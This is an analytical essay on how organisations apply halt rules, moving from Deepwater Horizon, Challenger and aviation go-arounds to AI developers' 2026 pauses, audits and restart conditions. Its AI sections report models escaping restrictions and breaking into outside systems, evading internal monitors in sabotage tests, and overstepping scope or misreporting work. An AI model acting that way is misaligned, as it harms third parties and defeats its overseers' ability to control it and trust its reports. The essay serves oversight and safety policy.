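On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the project was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Operating the rig cost BP roughly $1 million a day.

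The commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, most of which saved time. One concerned centralisers, devices that hold a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. Halliburton, the cement contractor, concluded from computer modelling that the well needed more than the six BP had on hand. A BP engineer had 15 more flown to the rig, but the well's manager objected that they would take ten hours to install. The team also mistakenly believed that the new ones were the wrong kind, and went ahead with six.

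Ten hours of rig time cost about $400,000, and the disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. The delay was worth accepting if the extra centralisers lowered the chance of a blowout by more than about 1 in 150,000. Investigators never established that the extra centralisers would have prevented the blowout. But nobody at BP made even a rough comparison of this kind, and the commission found that BP had no adequate system for checking whether time-saving decisions were safe overall.

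BP did use a written rule for another decision. A contractor's team was on the rig to test the cement, but BP's plan called for the test only if fluid had leaked into the rock during cementing. The crew saw no such leak, so BP sent the team home on the morning of the blowout. BP had followed its rule, but the trigger was poor, because cement can stay in the well and still fail to seal it.

That evening, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check whether anything would flow in. They released the pressure in the drill pipe three times. It should have stayed at zero, but it built up again each time, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew accepted a harmless explanation for the reading, then measured a different pipe, saw no flow and declared the test passed. Neither BP nor the rig's owner had written down what counted as a pass, so a crew six weeks behind schedule could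 keep looking for a reading that would justify continuing.

### Gradual acceptance or a knowing gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the Challenger decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which she called the normalisation of deviance. People see a sign of danger, examine it, find a reason to accept it and carry on. When nothing goes wrong, they judge the next sign against what they have already accepted, not against the original standard. On her account, most of those involved followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes how she applied the theory to both Challenger and Columbia. It adds that poor communication between layers of management, which she calls "structural secrecy", made the problem worse.

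A simpler account is that managers knew about the danger and took the risk to protect the schedule. According to the summary in *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the presidential commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The words "should have known" make that conclusion consistent with either account.

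Managers who were knowingly gambling would have had reason to hide the damage, while managers who had come to see it as normal, as Vaughan argues, would have recorded it openly, with their engineers' agreement. Much of the evidence from 1984 and 1985 fits Vaughan's account. NASA's reviews openly accepted some erosion, and in August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol showed headquarters a full history of it and concluded that flying was safe. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable flying at temperatures NASA had already experienced.

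Other evidence fits less well. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in writing that a failed seal could kill people. Marshall left the launch constraint out of its briefings to senior managers. Earlier that year, an 18-page analysis that said cold made leaks more likely reached the top-level review as a single page that did not mention temperature. This could have been concealment, or just the usual shortening of a technical report for busy executives.

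Gradual acceptance does not explain the decision made the night before Challenger's launch. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so managers had no earlier acceptance to rely on, and the engineers objected directly. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. They knew they were overriding a warning, although nothing suggests that they expected to lose the crew. Columbia fits Vaughan's theory better, because NASA had seen foam fall for two decades. The Columbia board agreed with her, but she wrote most of the relevant chapter of its report, so its agreement is not independent support. At Macondo, the team made its main decisions within days, which left little time for gradual acceptance.

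The threat of dismissal may deter a manager who knowingly takes a serious risk, but not one who sincerely thinks the danger is small. To catch the second manager, someone outside the team has to compare each decision with the limit the company originally wrote.

### A clear limit that pilots ignore

Airline pilots usually ignore their halt rule, even though its trigger is much clearer than the evidence Challenger's managers could argue about. An approach to landing is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is lined up with the runway at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and wheels in position. If the approach is not stable, airlines' policies require pilots to go around, which means climbing away and trying the landing again.

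About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots break off only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and pilots break off about 12 of them and continue the other 388.

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the final report of the foundation's study, Blajev and Curtis (2017) looked for the reasons through two worldwide online surveys, one of pilots and one of airline managers. Pilots did not consider the criteria realistic for everyday flying. They also had little awareness of the risks of continuing, and crews communicated poorly about the decision. Managers had little idea of how much the problem contributed to accidents, and generally did nothing when pilots broke the policy. A pilot who lands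 safely from an unstable approach therefore arrives on time and usually faces no consequences.

The pilots' doubts about the criteria are reasonable. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had flown a fully stable approach. Blajev and Curtis accept that the foundation's guidance may call for go-arounds when the risk is very low.

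Their estimate of the benefit of better compliance is too high, or at least unsupported. They report that about 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. They multiply these figures to conclude that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. But the 83% applies only to runway excursions, and other landing accidents may be harder to prevent.

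The report recommends more realistic criteria, compliance targets, and follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. It suggests that automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective single measure. The foundation drafted looser criteria but planned to test them in operation before adopting them. An airline that runs such a trial is also changing a limit that pilots find inconvenient, but no particular flight depends on the result, and the trial could show that the old limit was right.

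The invented developer's staff could easily come to see its rule the way pilots see theirs, because most alarms from its biological test would be false. Keeping a rule that everyone ignores is worse than openly loosening it between launches, because outsiders will still believe it works.

### The same signs at AI companies

These cases suggest four warning signs, though each can have an innocent explanation: managers waive the same rule repeatedly, staff have to prove that a system is dangerous rather than that it is safe, tests get shorter, and someone redefines a limit just before it would stop work.

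Repeated waivers are the hardest warning sign to find at AI companies, because developers rarely call a decision a waiver. xAI's framework did not provide for exceptions, so when the company released a model that exceeded its dishonesty limit, there was no waiver to count. A lack of published waivers is weak evidence that a company follows its rules, since NASA had no waiver on file for Challenger's last flight.

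The record on the burden of proof is mixed but in some ways encouraging. Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI with Astra, both acted when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. Anthropic faced a harder case in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated research. In the log of policy changes it has kept since 2023, Anthropic (2023) says it determined that the model had not, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic did not demand proof of danger, and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But when the evidence depends mostly on judgment, a company can reverse the burden of proof without noticing, as Lund did.

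Reports of shortened tests have mostly concerned OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to assess new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and they predate OpenAI's decision to delay Astra in 2026.

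OpenAI's explanation could be true, because a computer can run in an hour what once took a team a month. The explanation is weaker for dangers that people find by exploring. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding a flaw on each day of testing, and takes three weeks on average to find it. A one-week test would miss the flaw about 72% of the time, and an eight-week test about 7%. Either test could end in a pass, and a reader who saw only the result would not know which test had been run.

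In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed a small lapse. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A three-day delay would matter little even under the testing rules for nuclear plants. But Anthropic also doubled the interval to six months and published a sensible reason, which was to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. As a result, a model's abilities can now grow for twice as long between scheduled tests.

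Anthropic's log also contains the clearest example of a limit that changed just before it applied. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of thieves its protections must stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard.

Before the amendment, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company who were both very skilled and working for a government. Afterwards it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer who planned to steal the model for money, or an ordinary employee whom a foreign government had blackmailed.

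Anthropic called this a minor revision. The standard still covered outside hackers, and the change does not show that the company removed any protection, since its plans for ASL-3 had included a programme against insider threats. Anthropic may also have promised more in the old wording than anyone could deliver. But it narrowed its promise just before it first had to keep it. An outsider would most need to know whether Opus 4 would have met the old standard, and the public record does not settle that.

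Other developers have made their limits vaguer, which also makes them less likely to stop anything. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. Google's earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for automated research, while the later version mentioned only "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that such changes may reflect learning, but that outsiders cannot tell whether they do when the company gives no reasons. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it removed its commitment to pause in 2026.

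The warning signs in a policy revision are that it makes a halt less likely and that a launch depended on it. Frequent revision alone is not one. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between late February and late May 2026, and one of them strengthened oversight by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### What a waiver log and an audit would need to record

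A log of only approved waivers would miss most of this. The invented developer would need to keep the following records for each launch.

| Warning sign | What to record | What should prompt an outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated waivers | The trigger, the approver, the reasons, an expiry date and the number of earlier waivers for that trigger | A second waiver of the same trigger within a year |
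| Reversed burden of proof | The evidence the rule required, who had to supply it, and every recommendation that someone later changed | An approval that rests on nobody having proved danger |
| Shortened tests | Planned and actual hours, any methods left out, and when the company announced its launch date | Any cut made after that announcement |
| Redefined limits | The old and new wording, who asked for the change and when, and the test results available at the time | A change between the start of testing and the release |

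The log should also compare every result with the original limit. Suppose the developer's rule requires a model's filters to withstand 200 hours of attempts by outside testers to bypass them. Testers bypass one model's filters after 190 hours, and the board grants a waiver because the result is close. The filters on the next two models last 170 and 140 hours. Each result is less than 20% below the one before, so a board that looks only at the previous launch may see a small decline each time, even though the third model falls 30% short of the original limit.

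Expiry dates on waivers would have helped at NASA. If each waiver of the O-ring constraint had covered only one flight, and a second waiver had needed approval from outside the booster project, Mulloy would have had to explain the problem to a more senior manager within weeks of imposing the constraint.

An auditor must also look for decisions that were never logged. Aircraft record their height and speed automatically, so an airline can count unstable approaches without relying on pilots to report them. The developer's testing software could record every run, including abandoned ones. The auditor could check whether each result that met a trigger led to a stop or a signed waiver. The share that led to a stop is the developer's equivalent of the pilots' 3%.

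Few companies have promised anything like this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they graded, including OpenAI's and Meta's, no credit for internal audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, committed to annual external audits of its compliance. In the version of its policy that they graded, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether the company had followed its procedures.

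A procedural audit is worth having, because at NASA it would have shown that nobody had told senior managers about the launch constraint and that staff had marked an unsolved problem as closed. But it would have missed that the reasons for each waiver were poor, because Mulloy had the authority to accept them. The hypothetical developer's auditor should therefore be able to question the evidence as well as the paperwork, and should interview the testers separately from their managers.

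## Stopping and restarting at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see a company apply a halt rule, because most launches go ahead. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training and held back models. Most of these halts came after several developers began disclosing in July that models in testing or training had evaded restrictions and in some cases broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

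### OpenAI's halts in July and August

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI first paused the work it considered most likely to lead to another, which was every run in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while engineers isolated the training systems more strictly, tested them by attacking them, and extended monitoring to more of the work.

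OpenAI paused for two weeks because of what its models had done, not because a capability threshold required it. One of the two models that broke out was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cyberattacks rather than "Critical".

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. So the next day it announced a pause in all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights.

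The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework's 2025 version, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI had not decided in advance what would let work on such a model resume, and it was still defining its new security requirements in the weeks after the break-in.

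Some Astra training and testing already met the requirements and continued. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the secured systems. That was sensible, because stopping safety research for as long as everything else would delay the fixes needed to end the halt. On 18 August, many workloads were still waiting to move, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to check how the model behaved.

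OpenAI put the new requirements in place and restarted the large run on 28 August, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. When it announced the restart four days later, it did not say which test results had justified the decision or who had approved it. It also did not say how much the delay had cost. Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that OpenAI was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

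Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the break-in, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that its two-week pause had covered some of Astra's training, which partly answers his criticism. But OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools, so some work on Astra may have gone ahead with less supervision than the company later thought necessary.

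### The evidence for releasing Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Requests that get past Astra's own refusals then face separate filters and monitoring. Astra's refusal rate is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not publish a rate below which it would have held the model back, so executives could also have called 80% a large improvement.

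Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage tasks. But OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. A rule requiring monitoring to work at least as well on Astra as on Sol would have blocked the release, while a rule requiring only fewer violations in tests would have allowed it. OpenAI had not published either rule beforehand, so it had to weigh the two kinds of evidence when the model was nearly ready.

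OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the first stage as a chance for businesses to deal with vulnerabilities. A few days is not long to repair software, so OpenAI probably reduced the danger more by reserving Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers than by staggering the release.

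### The September training pause

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

Five days earlier, OpenAI had been slow to stop a single training run. Its monitoring detected an agent's unauthorised outside access after about 15 minutes, and a reviewer started work three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts was meant to prevent such delays, but the monitoring system had not rated every such case as severely as OpenAI expected.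 When an agent failed to find the information it was looking for, reviewers had also sometimes assumed that it had failed to gain outside access.

A 30-minute limit is of little use if nobody recognises that it has started. OpenAI's newer Control Room has the same problem, because someone still has to order it to cut off the job. A company could reduce the delay by applying the time limit to any confirmed contact with an outside system, whatever the agent gained from it.

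OpenAI planned to start a new training run with additional alignment measures and tests rather than resume training the model involved. This is stricter than repairing the training environment and carrying on, because a model that has been rewarded for getting round restrictions may try again in the repaired environment. The company also added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access, and looked for other indirect routes to the internet.

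The August repairs were meant to prevent such access. OpenAI had designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a way out, and it had tested its defences by attacking them. Yet the agent got out 23 days after the large training run restarted. Testing can confirm that a known route is closed, but it provides much weaker evidence that no other route exists. When a company restarts, it should therefore plan for another halt, as OpenAI now does.

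### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after pausing training, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

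Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. If a user asks for a file and the computer denies access, a lazy model stops at the first error message. A persistent one may look for another copy, which is useful, but it may also try a colleague's password, which exceeds its scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI was holding back a product with an improvement customers would quickly notice.

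OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for some hazards, but not for scope or honest reporting. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high" but did not give a score. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a published score from September, outsiders could not check whether the successor had passed a test that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI had changed its standard.

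### Anthropic's halts before November

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a limited group because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). A company can lose that kind of lead even if its sales hold up, because competitors have time to release similarly capable models.

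Anthropic began to hold Mythos back in February, the same month it dropped cyber operations from its written policy, so the policy does not explain the decision. Its executives accepted a costly delay over a hazard the policy no longer covered, which is good evidence that they were willing to act without a rule. However, other executives could have released Mythos widely without breaking the policy.

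That summer, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan. It disclosed the pause around the start of September. OpenAI had also disclosed its two-week pause only afterward, so outsiders could not question either company's conditions for restarting while the company was still setting them.

### Three delays in Amodei's November essay

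On 30 November, Amodei published an essay that described three separate delays:

- **General release.** Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had found them below the standard it thought more capable models needed.
- **Internal deployment.** It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
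- **Pre-training.** It had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

News reports conflated the delays to pre-training and general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted the passages on general release and internal deployment but described the public release as six weeks late. The six weeks apply only to pre-training. General releases are waiting for better classifiers, which could take more or less than six weeks. The distinction matters because better classifiers would reduce misuse by customers but would not stop a thief from copying the weights.

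Amodei said no incident had prompted the pre-training delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many remain.

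Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which would recover some of the lost time.

The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

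Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone will decide when it is ready to start. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The newsletter's claim that Anthropic's current products arrived on schedule is weaker. If outsiders cannot see the training schedule, they cannot see the original launch dates either, and Amodei says some launches moved.

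Outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside Anthropic and could check planned start dates, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. On the day it decides on a future delay, Anthropic could give evaluators the planned start date and its reasons for moving it, which would make the delay easier to verify.

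### A fixed wait before using new models in research

Anthropic is also trying a rule that applies even without a warning sign. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to keep a new model from immediately improving its successor and to give researchers time to study it, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require at first.

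A fixed wait adds proportionally more to development time as research speeds up. Two extra weeks make a 20-week cycle for developing a new generation 10% longer, but if AI cuts that cycle to four weeks, the same wait makes it 50% longer. These figures assume the company cannot use the waiting time for other capability research. In practice it can keep using older models, so the real delay would be smaller.

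Anyone at Anthropic can check the count of 14, but deciding which work the rule covers takes judgment. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. A project that makes a model better at finding errors in its own code could count as safety work or capability work, and Anthropic itself decides which. The invented developer could have an outside evaluator classify disputed projects before each model finishes training.

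The wait applies whether or not Anthropic thinks it has reached its threshold for automated research, which is useful because the threshold is hard to judge. In the weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the two measures use different baselines, and well-specified tasks are only part of AI progress. A company could argue for months about whether the threshold applied, but the 14-day wait starts as soon as training ends.

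### How far written rules caused the halts

The table compares the main halts by how long they lasted and whether the company had published a trigger beforehand.

| Work halted | Duration | Published trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wider release of Claude Mythos | February to June | No; Anthropic's policy no longer covered cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning after the July break-in | Two weeks | No |
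| Astra work below the new security requirements | From 7 August, until each workload met them | Yes, the Critical threshold |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | In part; the break-in also contributed |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | No; it had dropped its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models | From 25 September, with no end date announced | No |
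| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra | No published score |
| Anthropic's general releases | Until its classifiers improve | Anthropic cited its own standard, without a figure |
| Full internal deployment at Anthropic | While it tested the model and strengthened controls | No published score |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | At least six weeks | No |

Only the pause in Astra work clearly followed from a published trigger, and even then OpenAI used judgment, pausing before it was sure the model had reached the threshold.

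The companies can fairly argue that they used judgment to catch dangers their rules had missed. A strict reading of OpenAI's thresholds would have let training continue after the break-in, because Sol was only at the High level. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed to go beyond its framework. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", according to ETV Bharat. Companies can also use judgment to act before anything has gone wrong, as Anthropic did with its pre-training delay.

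The table lists only the occasions when executives chose to stop. Outsiders do not know how often the same executives considered a halt and decided against it, so a list of halts cannot show how good their judgment is. If they stopped two launches and approved eight equally dangerous ones, the public record would contain two examples of caution.

People who trust their own judgment may also not notice when it fails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong, or why he would then stop. Amodei could answer by naming in advance test results that would change his mind.

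Others doubt the companies' motives or think they are doing too little. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI developers had warned for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not put them in place themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the November measures a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, a six-week delay is far too short even if Anthropic carries it out perfectly.

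The record supports giving executives discretion to stop work but not to restart it. Halting for a reason that nobody wrote down will probably cause some unnecessary delay, but ending a halt with the same freedom may lead the company to release or train a dangerous model when the pressure to proceed is greatest. The invented developer could therefore let its chief executive stop anything for any reason, but require a written restart condition within two days of every stop.

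Both companies have turned some of what they learned into rules. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use models like Astra internally, in addition to its 30-minute rule. On 18 November it published a new safety framework that covers the whole life of a frontier model, according to 凤凰网. An unplanned halt is more useful if the company afterwards defines what will trigger the next one, because that decision will depend less on who is in charge.

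### What a restart condition should contain

On 1 March the invented developer has stopped general release because outside testers got round its biological filters. Its rule allows a restart once outside testers repeat the test and fail. That is more definite than OpenAI's promise in September to resume when it was "confident", but it leaves out how long the testers must try and what happens if they succeed. A fuller version would look like this:

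| Part | The developer's condition |
|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers explain how the testers got through and why earlier tests missed the weakness |
| Evidence | Outside testers fail to get through in 200 hours, half of them spent on methods nobody tried in February |
| Failed attempts | Any change to the filters restarts the 200 hours; after two failures, outside experts review the whole design |
| Decider | The safety officer, after hearing directly from the testers |
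| Stages | One week of limited release, then general release |
| Renewed halt | Any confirmed case in which a user gets dangerous biological help |
| Review date | 29 March, with no automatic restart |

The testers need to spend time on new methods because of what happened at OpenAI in September. Suppose they got through in February by spreading a dangerous request over several conversations. The engineers could block that trick and pass an identical test, even though the same request would still work when hidden in an uploaded file.

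Even 200 hours of testing would not catch every weak filter. If testers find a way through once every 100 hours on average, and are equally likely to find one at any time, they have about a 14% chance of finding nothing in 200 hours. Allowing up to five attempts at the test would raise the chance of a false pass to about 52%, so the condition requires the design to go to outside experts after two failures.

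A limited release gives the developer another chance to find what the testers missed. If a week of limited release earns a third of the usual revenue, it costs $200 million. In the earlier example, a model that passed its test still had a 0.65% chance of being dangerous. At an expected loss of $100 billion per dangerous release, that risk comes to about $650 million. If the repaired model carries the same risk, the extra week is worth its cost only if it would catch at least 31% of the remaining dangerous cases. The developer should therefore choose users whose activity it can monitor closely and have testers keep attacking the filters during that week, because it would probably learn too little by releasing the model to fewer people and waiting for complaints.

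The condition also has to specify what may restart. For the biological hazard, the developer can release the same model with better filters, because the weakness was in the filters. If the developer had stopped because its model sabotaged code, better monitoring would not change the model's behaviour. The developer should either train a new model, as in OpenAI's September plan, or show through tests designed by outsiders that retraining has removed the behaviour.

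Finally, the review date should not become a new launch date. Anthropic said it would extend its pre-training delay if it was not satisfied by January, which could force anyone with doubts to argue for more time. The invented developer's condition puts the burden on those who want to proceed. If the testers have completed only 150 hours by 29 March, the model stays unreleased without the safety officer having to persuade anyone to extend the halt.

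## Keeping the rule when competitors do not stop

On 1 March, the invented developer holds its model back, and a rival whose model has the same weakness launches on time. Customers who would have waited four weeks for the repairs can now buy from the rival. The developer's board has to decide whether the halt still protects anyone, and whether the company can keep the rule if each halt sends customers to a less careful competitor.

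### What each company gains by stopping

Suppose each company can either stop for four weeks or release on time. If both stop, most customers wait, and each company loses $0.2 billion. A company that stops alone loses the full $1.2 billion, and its rival gains $0.2 billion. Each release also costs both companies an expected $0.6 billion, because if investigators traced a pandemic to any AI model, the whole industry would face lawsuits and bans. The table gives the developer's result first and the rival's second, in billions of dollars.

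| | Rival stops | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | −0.2, −0.2 | −1.8, −0.4 |
| Developer releases | −0.4, −1.8 | −1.2, −1.2 |

Both companies do best if both stop. But a developer that expects its rival to release should release too, since losing $1.2 billion is better than losing $1.8 billion. With these figures, it should stop only if it is at least 75% sure its rival will stop too. If there are twelve developers and one launch is enough to draw the customers away, each of the other eleven would have to be about 97% likely to stop.

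This is an assurance game, and the companies can solve it with reliable information about each other. Information is not enough if the rival gains more business when a company halts. Suppose that gain is $1 billion instead of $0.2 billion. A company that releases alone then nets $0.4 billion, so each does better by releasing whatever the other does, although both would rather stop together than race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios makes the same comparison in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company would keep an agreement to stop unless breaking it carried a penalty. With a fine of more than $600 million, stopping would cost less than releasing whatever the rival did.

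Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, does not think the prisoner's dilemma fits competition between AI companies. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company that doubts the danger would leave the $0.6 billion out of its calculations and would rather race than join a halt, so it would stop only if forced.

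The table leaves out harm to the public. Based on the earlier figures, releasing a model after it fails a biological test would cause about $19 billion in expected harm. If the rival has already launched, the developer's model adds less than that, because a terrorist could use the rival's model instead. It may still add some harm, because someone who cannot get past one company's filters may get past the other's. The developer's four-week halt avoids more harm than it costs if its own model would add more than about 6% of the $19 billion.

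### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The promise did not depend on rivals doing the same.

Anthropic's escape clause was narrow at first. According to Williams and Freund, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own models would then add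 little risk. If it did so, the company would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise and split its policy into measures it plans to take whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist, for instance, the company plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security close to Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to stop governments from stealing a model. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone.

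Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, federal policy had turned towards competitiveness, and a company acting alone might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards. RAND, for example, describes its Level 5 as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

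### Commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy contains three narrower commitments, each of which depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | Delay work as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | It can make the argument, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
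| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying work as needed | It catches up with them |
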